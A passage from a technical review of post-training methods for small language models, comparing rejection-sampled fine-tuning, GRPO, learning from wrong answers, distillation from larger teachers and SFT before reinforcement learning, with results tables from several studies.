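| 100 mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 (4.8 to 13.7) |
| 73 curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 (6.7 to 15.1) |

RFT hardly changed greedy accuracy, so nearly all of GRPO's lead comes from its own improvement over the untrained model. Chaudhry planned only the curated comparison before seeing the test results and added the other two afterward. The added comparisons are still useful because they show that GRPO leads by a similar margin when both methods get the same number of completions.

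These scores are not comparable with those of Bauer and colleagues, because Chaudhry changed the problem generator, allowed 4,352 tokens per answer and accepted more answer formats. The format rule matters because Chaudhry's first version rejected common formats such as bold type, and 24 percent of the problems it labelled hard had correct answers in a format it did not accept.

RFT scored 2.7 points lower with the curated problem set than with the mixed one, although Chaudhry had predicted that curation would recover most of GRPO's lead. Curation removed 20 hard problems and seven easy ones from the mixed set, along with 1,308 correct completions. Most of those completions probably came from the seven easy problems, since the model had solved each of them eight times out of eight and had 192 attempts at each. Problems that the model never solves add nothing to RFT, so there was little harmful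 material to filter out.

GRPO also scored about the same on the curated and mixed sets, but it filters the problems itself during training. On the mixed problems, the share of groups with uniform scores rose from 26–29 percent in the first 25 steps to 61–70 percent in the last 25.

Chaudhry's results only weakly support the advantage of mixed problems. RFT scored 3.7 points higher when trained on the mixed set than on the easy one. GRPO scored 4.4 points higher, which was within the range Chaudhry had decided to treat as noise. Bauer and colleagues had found a 22-point difference between training on 100 easy and 100 mixed problems, largely because performance collapsed in training on the easy ones. In contrast, none of Chaudhry's three GRPO runs on easy problems ended below the untrained model.

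### Where GRPO's gain came from

Most of the gain came from hard problems. The untrained model solved 29.0 percent of the hard test problems, and the RFT models solved between 23.3 and 29.7 percent. The GRPO models solved 40.7 percent after training on easy problems, 52.7 percent after training on curated ones and 58.0 percent after training on mixed ones. The untrained model already solved 92.0 percent of the easy test problems, so there was little room for improvement on those.

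RFT did improve the model, although the improvement doesn't show up with greedy decoding. When Chaudhry sampled eight completions per test problem, average accuracy was 42.5 percent for the untrained model, 51.2 to 54.4 percent for the RFT models and 70.1 to 77.1 percent for the GRPO models. RFT's improvement may come mostly from better formatting. In a control run, Chaudhry used GRPO to reward every finished completion that clearly stated a final answer, right or wrong. Sampled accuracy rose to 60.3 percent, higher than for any RFT model.

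Format does not explain GRPO's gain in greedy accuracy. With the same mixed problems and the same seed, correct rewards raised greedy accuracy to 78.7 percent, while the format reward lowered it to 63.7 percent and random rewards to 47.7 percent. Each control was a single run, but the differences are large. Random rewards had raised the scores of some Qwen models on old maths tests, but a program generated new counting problems for this comparison, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

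The controls also show that a gain on another task may not mean a skill has carried over. Accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, rose from 88.0 percent to about 93 percent after GRPO training on counting, but the format reward alone raised it to 93.2 percent.

GRPO made the model reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but it did not increase the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts. Chaudhry gave each model 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems. The untrained model solved 98.0 percent of them at least once, and the GRPO models solved 95.7 to 96.7 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

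### Weaknesses of the comparison

Models trained with GRPO wrote longer answers than those trained with RFT and reached the token limit more often, and Chaudhry scored every cut-off answer as wrong. This put GRPO at a disadvantage on the main test. GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points there even if every cut-off RFT answer had been right and every cut-off GRPO answer wrong. On a second test, with wider ranges and more steps than any training problem, the limit cut off between 20 and 55 percent of the GRPO answers, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion from that test. When Chaudhry doubled the limit in an exploratory check, GRPO training on the curated set led RFT by 15.0 points on the main test and 11.5 on the harder one.

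A more serious weakness is that Chaudhry's version of RFT kept every correct completion, so easy problems dominated its training data. In the mixed set, the 34 hard problems supplied 595 of 7,961 examples, or 7 percent. A cap of ten examples per problem could have raised that share to as much as 30 percent. Since GRPO gained most on hard problems, a capped version of RFT might have come closer to matching it.

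Chaudhry tested one model on one artificial task and used LoRA throughout. The three RFT seeds used the same sampled completions, so their spread probably understates how much RFT results vary. Running the same model on a different machine changed test accuracy by up to 2.3 points, which is small compared with GRPO's lead but close to the effects of curation and mixed difficulty on RFT.

GRPO also took longer to train. A run on the mixed problems took about nine hours on one H100 processor, compared with a little over two for RFT, though the RFT figure leaves out tuning and the initial sampling.

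### The case that GRPO is filtered fine-tuning

Several papers argue that GRPO is essentially fine-tuning on filtered samples. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes methods like RFT as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0. *RL in Name Only?* starts from GRPO and arrives at a kind of fine-tuning. Within a group, all correct completions have the same advantage, and so do all wrong ones. If the share of correct completions is p, the two advantages are

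correct: +√((1−p)/p)  wrong: −√(p/(1−p))

Without clipping and the KL penalty, a GRPO update is therefore SFT on the correct completions with one weight and SFT in reverse on the wrong ones with another. The paper tested whether the exact weights matter by giving right and wrong completions equal weight, sampling from the current model throughout, and skipping groups whose completions all scored the same. It also tested training on only the right completions and on only the wrong ones. One task was Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.

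| Model and task | GRPO | Right and wrong, equal weights | Right only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9% | 55.7% | 51.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7% | 37.9% | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2% | 76.4% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4% | 65.9% | 53.6% | 0.0% |

Equal weights came close to GRPO in three of the four cases, so the exact weighting seems to matter little. But the equal-weight method, although called "fine-tuning", lowers the probability of wrong completions, which RFT never does. The fairer comparison with RFT therefore uses only the right completions. In that comparison, GRPO ranges from 18 points ahead on Countdown with the larger model to 6 points behind with the smaller one.

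*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case for training on correct completions alone. Each iteration drew 1,024 problems from a pool of about 860,000 and sampled four completions per problem from the current model. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain fine-tuning on the correct completions raised the average score on three maths tests from 23.6 to 52.3 percent. Adding GRPO's probability ratios and clipping raised it to 56.1 percent, while GRPO itself averaged 56.3 percent. With Llama-3.2-3B, correct-only training with these additions scored 27.6 percent and GRPO scored 28.4 percent. The correct-only method learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed as the model's outputs became less varied.

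Xiong and colleagues attribute GRPO's success mainly to the fact that groups in which every completion is wrong have no effect on its training. They compared it with a simpler method that gives each right completion +1 and each wrong one −1, with no baseline. Under that method, an all-wrong group makes every completion in it less likely without making any particular alternative more likely. Removing such groups improved the results greatly. However, their explanation is incomplete, because subtracting the group's mean score also cancels all-wrong groups, and that change alone did not raise the reward in their experiments.

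Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to the difficulty of the problems it learns from. They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters that take images as well as text, on tasks such as naming the object in a photograph. The SFT targets were the correct labels, so the models trained even on pictures they had got wrong in all eight attempts. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on such hard pictures raised its accuracy on similar photographs by 7 points but lowered its accuracy on drawings and other artistic versions of the objects by 14.

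SFT outperformed GRPO on unfamiliar data when the hard examples were left out. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.6 percent after ordinary SFT, 59.5 after GRPO and 62.1 after SFT without the hard examples. The filtered SFT also took between a fifth and a third of GRPO's training time. Chaudhry's curated set used a similar filter with no benefit, but the two results are compatible because Lu and colleagues removed correct labels that the model could not yet produce itself, and RFT has no such labels. Their best version also kept the easy examples, some of which Chaudhry's filter dropped.

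A second experiment by Lu and colleagues is closer to RFT. They fine-tuned both models on their own correct solutions to school problems with pictures and compared the results with GRPO on six tests. The smaller model averaged 47.6 percent with fine-tuning and 48.1 percent with GRPO, and the larger averaged 53.2 and 53.1 percent. The comparison leaves out the models' starting scores, so the two methods may have scored about the same because neither taught the models much.

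### What a model learns from wrong answers

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the two halves of reinforcement learning separately by training one version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that learned only from correct completions and another that learned only from wrong ones. They used 7,500 problems from MATH and generated eight new completions each time a problem came up.

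| Completions used in training | Pass@1 on MATH | Pass@256 on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| correct only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| wrong only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| both, with a tenth of the weight on correct ones | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Training only on failures scored within a point of GRPO on single attempts and kept the untrained model's success rate over 256 attempts, while training only on successes lowered that rate by almost 6 points.

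The reason is how a model turns its scores for all possible tokens into probabilities. A reward raises the scores of the tokens the model generated and lowers all the others, including any that would also have led to a right answer. A penalty lowers the scores of the generated tokens and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose a model gives "16" a probability of 0.5, "17" 0.3 and "33" 0.2, and it wrongly writes "17". One penalty update with a step size of 1 changes the probabilities to about 0.68, 0.12 and 0.20. Nearly all the probability that "17" loses goes to the correct answer, "16", because it was already the most likely alternative.

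If the correct answer had started at 0.001, it would have gained almost nothing. Penalties therefore work best when the model already leans toward good answers, as Qwen models do in mathematics. This may be why training on wrong completions alone scored zero on Countdown in *RL in Name Only?*, although it did well on GSM8K. The paper suggests that harder tasks need correct examples.

The kind of wrong answer may matter too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Hamdan and Yuret in which models learned considerably more from near misses than from random wrong answers. The paper itself proposes training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning as further training data.

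### Whether fresh sampling explains the disagreement

Chaudhry found a large gap between GRPO and training on correct completions, while Xiong and colleagues found almost none. One difference is that Chaudhry's RFT sampled once, from the untrained model, whereas Xiong and colleagues sampled from the current model in every iteration.

Chaudhry tested part of this explanation by running three rounds of RFT on the curated problems, drawing new samples from the latest model for the second and third rounds. Greedy accuracy rose from 66.9 to 70.1 percent, which closes 3.2 points, or about 30 percent, of GRPO's 10.9-point lead. This gain may overstate the effect of fresh samples, because the three-round version also trained for more steps and on more examples. The gain is also not much larger than the variation between machines.

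The choice of measure does not explain the disagreement either. Xiong et al. and Zhu et al. report the accuracy of sampled answers, and Chaudhry's gap is even wider by that measure. The table uses it for all three studies.

| Study, model and task | Sampling for the correct-only method | Untrained | Correct only | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry, Qwen3-4B-Base, counting | once | 42.5% | 51.2% | 76.3% |
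| Chaudhry, Qwen3-4B-Base, counting | three rounds | 42.5% | 58.5% | 76.3% |
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three maths tests | every iteration | 23.6% | 56.1% | 56.3% |
| Xiong and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B, three maths tests | every iteration | 13.1% | 27.6% | 28.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | every iteration | 63.2% | 74.1% | 76.3% |
| *RL in Name Only?*, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | throughout | under 1% | 53.6% | 71.4% |

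Correct-only training with constant resampling usually comes close to GRPO, but Countdown is an exception. Zhu and colleagues found another with Qwen3-4B, set to answer without its usual long reasoning. GRPO raised its accuracy on MATH to 93.9 percent and training only on incorrect answers raised it to 94.0 percent, close to the 94.5 percent the model scores with long reasoning. Correct-only training brought no improvement, even though it also used fresh samples throughout. Rewarding the short answers the model already gave may have made it more likely to answer briefly.

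The number of problems is another likely cause. Xiong and colleagues had 860,000 problems and rarely had to repeat one, so the model could not simply memorise a few solutions. Chaudhry's RFT trained on dozens of solutions to the same 100 problems at least four times. GRPO also repeated each of those problems about 24 times, but it used new attempts each time and stopped learning from a problem once all eight attempts were right.

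Fresh sampling therefore explains part of the disagreement, and the wrong completions and the number of problems probably explain much of the rest. Two experiments that Chaudhry lists as untested would help separate these causes: RFT on the counting task with new samples at every step, and RFT with a cap on examples per problem. However, RFT that samples at every step needs much the same software as GRPO, so a developer would lose most of RFT's simplicity.

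### Weather questions: fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both

*Zephyrus-R1* (Yu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods on the more practical task of answering questions about weather data, such as "What is the minimum surface temperature in Antarctica?" The model writes Python code to query the data, reads the output and can try again before it answers. For numerical answers, the verifier usually gives full credit within 1 percent of the correct value and half credit within 5 percent. The model must also use the right data source, so a lucky guess gets no credit.

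For fine-tuning, Yu and colleagues kept at most two fully correct trajectories per question, preferring those with fewer code errors and fewer turns. This cap avoids the bias toward easy problems that Chaudhry's version of RFT has. They ran reinforcement learning for 44 steps with a method related to GRPO, starting from either the original model or the fine-tuned one. The table gives average scores, out of 1, on 125 held-out questions.

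| Training | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.394 | 0.648 |
| RFT | 0.498 | 0.675 |
| reinforcement learning | 0.572 | 0.687 |
| RFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.521 | 0.708 |

Reinforcement learning alone beat RFT at both model sizes, even with fewer attempts to learn from. For the 4-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning used 2,816 attempts, while RFT sampled about 5,700, an estimate based on its 1,801 successes and 31.7 percent success rate. RFT still achieved more than half of reinforcement learning's gain at that size.

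Using RFT before reinforcement learning helped the larger model slightly and held the smaller one back. Fine-tuning may have made the smaller model's attempts less varied, leaving reinforcement learning less to choose from, but Yu and colleagues did not test this. They trained each version once and used the same 125 questions to choose the best checkpoint, so the difference of 0.021 at 27 billion parameters could easily be chance. Reinforcement learning's lead of 0.074 over RFT at 4 billion parameters is more substantial.

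The gains came from better use of the data, since the untrained models already queried the right source more than 99 percent of the time. Yu and colleagues then trained the best 4-billion-parameter version to write full weather reports, with another language model as the judge. By the end, 2.4 percent of its attempts to run code failed to return valid data, compared with 21.5 percent for a model that had trained only on reports. Its reports scored only slightly higher, averaging 0.438 compared with 0.423.

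## Larger models as sources of worked answers

Off-policy distillation trains a small model, the student, on text from a larger model, the teacher, whereas rejection-sampled fine-tuning (RFT) and GRPO train the small model on its own text. The teacher writes solutions to the training problems, and the verifier discards those with a wrong result. The developer trains the student on the rest with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A teacher can also respond to the student's own attempts, but in off-policy distillation it only writes solutions.

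### What a teacher can supply

A problem that the student never solves contributes nothing to RFT or GRPO. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that their models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters solved none of a set of graph problems in 16 attempts, so they ran reinforcement learning on those problems only with models of 7 and 8 billion. SFT doesn't have this limit, because it raises the probability of a target text however unlikely the student was to write it. If the student solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the teacher solves it half the time, a correct solution takes about 1,000 samples from the student but only two from the teacher.

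A strong teacher also makes an imperfect verifier more useful, because it writes fewer wrong answers that the verifier could accept by mistake.

The drawback is that training now aims at something slightly different. Let P(y) be the probability that the student writes completion y, and Q(y) the probability that the teacher does. SFT on the teacher's correct answers moves the student's parameters in the direction

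Σ Q(y) ∇log P(y), summed over correct completions y

This would be the gradient of the student's pass rate if the answers were drawn from the student's distribution P. Because they are drawn from the teacher's distribution Q, training makes the student resemble the teacher, including in ways unrelated to correctness. For each token in the teacher's answer, the gradient on the token's logit is 1 minus the student's probability for that token. A number to which the student already gives probability 0.9 has a gradient of 0.1, while an unfamiliar opening such as "Wait", at 0.01, has a gradient of 0.99. Much of the early training can therefore go toward learning the teacher's writing style.

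### DeepSeek's comparison with direct reinforcement learning

In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same starting model. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on 800,000 examples produced with its large reasoning model, about 600,000 of which included reasoning. It also trained Qwen2.5-32B directly with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives accuracy on single sampled answers.

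| Starting model | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | distillation | 28.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | distillation | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distillation | 50.4% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | distillation | 69.7% | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distillation | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | distillation | 70.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% |
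| Qwen2-Math-7B | reinforcement learning | 22.3% | – |

Only the two rows for Qwen2.5-32B form a matched pair, and that model is larger than the small models considered here. On it, distillation beat reinforcement learning by 25.6 points on AIME and by 17 points on a programming test. At 7 billion parameters, the gap on AIME is wider, but the model trained by reinforcement learning was older. DeepSeek had also tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model early in the project. The answers grew longer and more repetitive, but accuracy on AIME did not meaningfully improve.

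Better reinforcement learning recipes have closed only a little of this gap. The DAPO changes to GRPO later brought the same 32-billion-parameter model to 50 percent on AIME 2024, still more than 20 points behind the distilled version. But the comparison covers only the student's training. DeepSeek first had to train the teacher, a 671-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning.

Distillation can also work with far fewer examples. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, collected the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and took one DeepSeek-R1 solution for each. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on all 920 solutions, although only 85.4 percent were correct. The resulting model solved AIME 2024 problems in 61.2 percent of attempts. Three published models trained from Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems, succeeded in between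 27.3 and 50.6 percent of attempts.

The teacher's examples also let the student solve problems it could not solve before. On the February 2025 HMMT competition, the untrained model solved 10 percent of the problems at least once in eight attempts. The distilled model solved 65 percent, and the best of the three reinforcement learning models solved 38 percent. Hu, Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to habits such as questioning an earlier step or trying another approach, which the untrained model rarely showed and reinforcement learning hardly increased. These habits also make answers longer. The distilled model wrote about 14,000 tokens per AIME 2024 problem, compared with 7,900 for the best reinforcement learning model.

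### When a strong teacher is too hard to follow

The cleanest comparison in both of those experiments was at 32 billion parameters. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested student models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that the smallest ones often learned more from simpler examples. They used the 7,500 training problems of MATH and made two comparisons. The first was between long reasoning, with reconsideration and corrections, and short, direct solutions, both from teachers with 32 billion parameters. The second was between solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher and those from a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

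| Student | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5% | 33.1% | 32.8% | 31.2% |
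| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2% | 31.5% | 25.6% | 25.1% |

Long reasoning starts to help students somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a larger teacher starts to help at a somewhat smaller size. Qwen2.5-3B served as its own small teacher, so that result amounts to a form of RFT. With a teacher 24 times larger, it scored only 0.3 points higher. That difference means little, since a single AIME problem changes the five-test average by 0.7 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter student's 7-point loss when trained on long reasoning is harder to dismiss.

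After training, the tokens whose ranking had changed most were style markers such as "wait" and "But", as expected given how strongly training pushes up unlikely tokens. Li and colleagues suspect that small students lack the subject knowledge to follow the reasoning behind the style. This is supported by the much smaller gap for a version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics.

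A mixture of examples worked better than either kind alone. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9 percent when trained on one part long reasoning to four parts short, and 45.8 percent when trained on examples from large and small teachers mixed in the same proportion.

The finding dates from February 2025 and probably depends on the amount of data. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student learned from long reasoning, but it started from a model specialised in mathematics and was trained on 800,000 examples. Short solutions are the safer first choice for a general-purpose student of 3 billion parameters or fewer trained on a few thousand examples.

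### A simple algorithm as the teacher

A teacher can be a program instead of a language model. In *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), the best teacher was a short algorithm. The task was to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked a request from an AI agent. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and whether the content includes credentials. The explanation must name a set of features whose values guarantee the decision regardless of the other features, and the set must contain no unnecessary features. A program can compute every such set exactly, so the verifier makes no errors.

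The model has no access to the policy. In each of its 30 turns, it can use either a probe, which returns the decision on an altered request, or a check, which tests whether a set of features is enough to force the decision. The algorithm uses only checks. It starts with all ten features and tries leaving out one at a time. If the remaining features still force the decision, the feature stays out; otherwise it goes back in. For an email with credentials sent to a public website, the algorithm keeps the tool because the check fails without it, and drops the user's role because the check still passes. After ten checks, only the tool, the domain and the credentials remain.

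Arunkumar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on either 148 traces of this algorithm or 148 traces from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They kept only the Claude traces that ended in an exact answer, so both sets were fully correct. They repeated each run with three seeds and tested the fine-tuned models on 64 requests under the same policy and 48 under three public policies not used in their training.

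| Training of Qwen3-4B | Exact, same policy, by seed | Mean | Exact, unfamiliar policies, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0% | 8% |
| 148 frontier traces | 53%, 41%, 36% | 43% | 54% |
| 148 algorithm traces | 69%, 88%, 97% | 84% | 47% |
| 2,000 algorithm traces | 92% (one seed) | 92% | 48% |

Under the familiar policy, the worst student of the algorithm beat the best student of the frontier models. This is probably because the algorithm always follows the same procedure, which 148 examples are enough to show in full. The frontier models chose each step by judgment, with extended thinking switched off, and their traces may not have shown the reasons for their choices. Their students copied the mix of probes and checks but did not learn when to stop. Opus and Sonnet averaged seven checks per request, while the student in the first run averaged 25.5.

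The value of the extra traces is less clear. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute a 23-point gain to increasing the number of traces from 148 to 2,000, but they compared the 2,000-trace student with the weakest of three students trained on 148. The 2,000-trace student scored 8 points above the average of those three and below the best of them.

The lead disappeared under unfamiliar policies. The student with 2,000 traces still named enough features to force the decision 94 percent of the time, but it often included unnecessary ones. It had learned a routine for ten features, and some of the new policies had only three or seven. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not trained on the task but was told to remove unnecessary features, was exact on all 47 requests it tried under the new policies and on 81 percent under the original policy. In a reverse experiment, a student trained on algorithm traces from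 public policies scored 92 percent on those policies and 28 percent on the original one.

A developer who has such an algorithm could simply run it, since it always finds an exact answer with the same ten checks. The experiment matters more for tasks where a procedure can produce training traces but cannot run after deployment, for example because it needs the stored answer.

### Verified plans from the model itself or from a teacher

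A student model that can solve some problems by reasoning at length may not need another model to supply worked answers. Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, tested this on plans for rearranging stacks of blocks after something has unexpectedly moved, using an independently written program to check each plan. The student, Qwen3-14B, is larger than a typical small model and can answer either directly or after long reasoning. Salas had it reason about 32 problems, with up to eight attempts at each, and it solved 24. Salas then trained the same model to write plans directly, using one verified plan from each solved problem. In a parallel experiment, Phi-4 learned from 24 verified plans written by a separate model, Phi-4-reasoning.

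| Correct plans out of 80 | Qwen3-14B, own plans | Phi-4, teacher's plans |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 1 | 2 |
| source of the plans, with long reasoning | 30 | 30 |
| after training | 57 | 51 |

Both students did better in one attempt than the source of their training plans. The trained Qwen model was also about 56 times faster than long reasoning. Salas repeated the Qwen training with eight other seeds and tested each resulting model three times. These tests gave between 45 and 70 correct plans, with an average of 58, a range that easily includes Phi-4's single result of 51. The two arms also used different starting models, so they cannot show whether a teacher's plans are better or worse than a model's own. Part of Phi-4's gain came from formatting, since only 35 of its 80 answers were well formed before training and all 80 were afterwards.

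Salas also tested how much the verifier's filtering mattered, using the plans Qwen had written for those 24 problems. Choosing one plan per problem with the verifier gave 24 correct training plans, letting the model choose gave 20, and choosing any well-formed plan gave 15. Models trained on these three sets, with eight seeds each, solved 39.0, 35.8 and 27.3 percent of new problems. As expected, sets with more correct plans gave better results, but the results varied so much between seeds that neither advantage of the verifier passed the test Salas had fixed in advance. As with the 920 unfiltered AIME solutions, a training set with some wrong answers was still useful.

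### What reinforcement learning adds after worked answers

Developers often run SFT on worked answers, then reinforcement learning, and report the total gain. Sagtani and Garg (2026) measured the gain from the second stage separately in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They generated 1,877 problems about faulty training runs of AI models. Each problem gives a configuration and log excerpts, and the model must name the fault, compute quantities such as the true batch size, and correct the settings. A program gives partial credit for each correct part. The worked answers came from the problem generator, so they are as accurate as any teacher's could be.

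Sagtani and Garg first asked whether Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct would learn more from 1,200 worked answers or from the verifier's rewards. In a pilot, one pass of SFT on the worked answers raised its average score on the hard problems from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO left it at 0.314. They then changed the question to what GRPO adds after SFT, and wrote down the comparisons and the wording of possible conclusions before the full run. That run used two passes of SFT and 60 steps of GRPO, and included a previously unused set of problems with new wording and new variants of the faults.

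| Training | Hard problems | New wording and variants |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

The planned tests covered problems that require calculation or involve interacting faults. On a scale of 0 to 100, GRPO after SFT added 0.22 points on the hard set, with a 95 percent interval from −0.06 to 0.51. On the new variants it added 0.33 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.68. These intervals account only for the choice of test problems. Each method had only one training run, so another seed might erase a gain of a third of a point.

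After SFT, the model could still have gained 17 points on the hard set, but its remaining errors were mostly consistent. Sagtani and Garg sampled three answers to each hard problem, and on 95 of the 160 problems that the SFT model had not mastered, all three had the same score. They hypothesize that GRPO cannot learn from such consistent errors because it needs answers to the same problem to differ in score, but they have not tested this directly.

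Sixty steps is also a short run. It covered 960 problem draws, fewer than the 1,200 problems available, and the learning rate was low. The counting experiment in which GRPO clearly beat RFT ran for 300 steps. Where developers can get accurate worked answers, it seems worth using them first and then judging reinforcement learning by how much it improves on the fine-tuned model instead of the untrained one.

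Arunkumar and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they applied 25 steps of reinforcement learning to a student model trained on the frontier models' worked answers. Its share of exact answers rose from 53 to 56 percent, a difference well within chance. In a second run, from another copy of that student, the share fell to 6 percent. When they started from the student trained on 2,000 algorithm traces, every completion in every group earned the same reward, so the model never changed.

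Reinforcement learning can still help after distillation. The $9 training run described earlier started from a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and improved it further. That model had a lot of room to improve, and its attempts at many problems presumably varied.

### Choosing a fine-tuned model for further training

The fine-tuned model with the highest score can be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. Suppose one model always solves 60 percent of the problems and never solves the others, while a second model solves every problem half the time. The first has the higher pass@1, 60 percent against 50, but GRPO cannot change it because its answers to any given problem are either all right or all wrong. For the second, 99 percent of groups of eight answers contain both right and wrong ones, and its pass@64 is almost 100 percent.

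In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found that real models also differ in this way. They fine-tuned models of 4 to 12 billion parameters on mathematical solutions in many ways, then trained them with GRPO and compared their scores before and after GRPO. The experiments took more than a million hours of processor time. The table shows how well the models' ranking after SFT predicted their ranking after GRPO, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

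| What varied in SFT | Model | Prediction from pass@1 | Prediction from pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Pass@1 after SFT had some use as a guide, but it favoured some choices that lowered the score after GRPO. Eight passes over the same examples gave a higher score after SFT than two passes, but a clearly lower one after GRPO. Training on only the shortest solutions raised the SFT score quickly, because they resembled what the model already wrote, but after GRPO the model often did worse than one trained on solutions of mixed length. For Qwen3-4B, more SFT greatly raised the score before reinforcement learning but lowered it afterwards.

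With the same amount of computation, two passes over half the examples usually gave better results than one pass over all of them, both before and after GRPO. Rising error on held-out solutions was a good warning that SFT had gone on too long. Kang and colleagues estimated pass@64 from 256 answers per problem. This takes a lot of computation, but much less than running reinforcement learning from every candidate, where a single run took up to five days.

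*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) changes SFT to keep more kinds of answers available. Ordinary SFT keeps raising the probability of every example, even those the model has already learned, which can lower the probability of other correct answers. TailSFT records the model's error on each example before training. In each batch, it skips the examples whose error has fallen most since then and trains on the rest.

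TailSFT raised the pass@16 of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and test, by up to 16.8 points, but its effect on pass@1 was mixed. Malladi and colleagues then ran GRPO from both kinds of fine-tuned model, with the following pass@1 results.

| SFT data and test | Standard SFT | TailSFT | Standard SFT, then GRPO | TailSFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct-2, hardest MATH-500 problems | 24.8% | 25.2% | 57.7% | 60.3% |
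| OpenMathInstruct-2, AIME 2022–2025 | 3.7% | 4.0% | 14.4% | 15.6% |
| BigCode, MBPP+ | 53.0% | 51.4% | 69.6% | 73.5% |
| Magicoder, MBPP+ | 55.4% | 54.6% | 70.5% | 73.2% |
| OpenCodeInstruct, MBPP+ | 58.3% | 55.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |

In all three programming comparisons, the TailSFT model started behind and finished ahead. Its final lead was larger where TailSFT had raised pass@16 more. The leads of 1.2 to 3.9 points are small compared with the gains from GRPO itself, but TailSFT adds very little computation.

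The content of the worked answers matters as well as how long a developer trains on them. Rahman and colleagues ran GRPO on only eight mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct nearly reached its maximum training reward after 55 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B after 170, but the Qwen model gained about three times as much on MATH-500. The Llama model often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support them, which suggests it was memorising. To correct this, they fine-tuned the base version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model before reinforcement learning, either on solutions with explicit reasoning or on final solutions to the same problems. Only the model fine-tuned on explicit reasoning went on to improve on new problems when the training data were scarce or the rewards unreliable.

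## Larger models as graders and correctors of the student's attempts

A student trained on a teacher's solutions learns to continue text the teacher wrote. When used, it has to continue its own text, including mistakes the teacher would not have made. The teacher can help by grading each token of the student's own attempts or by showing how it would have continued them.

### Compounding error and the DAgger remedy

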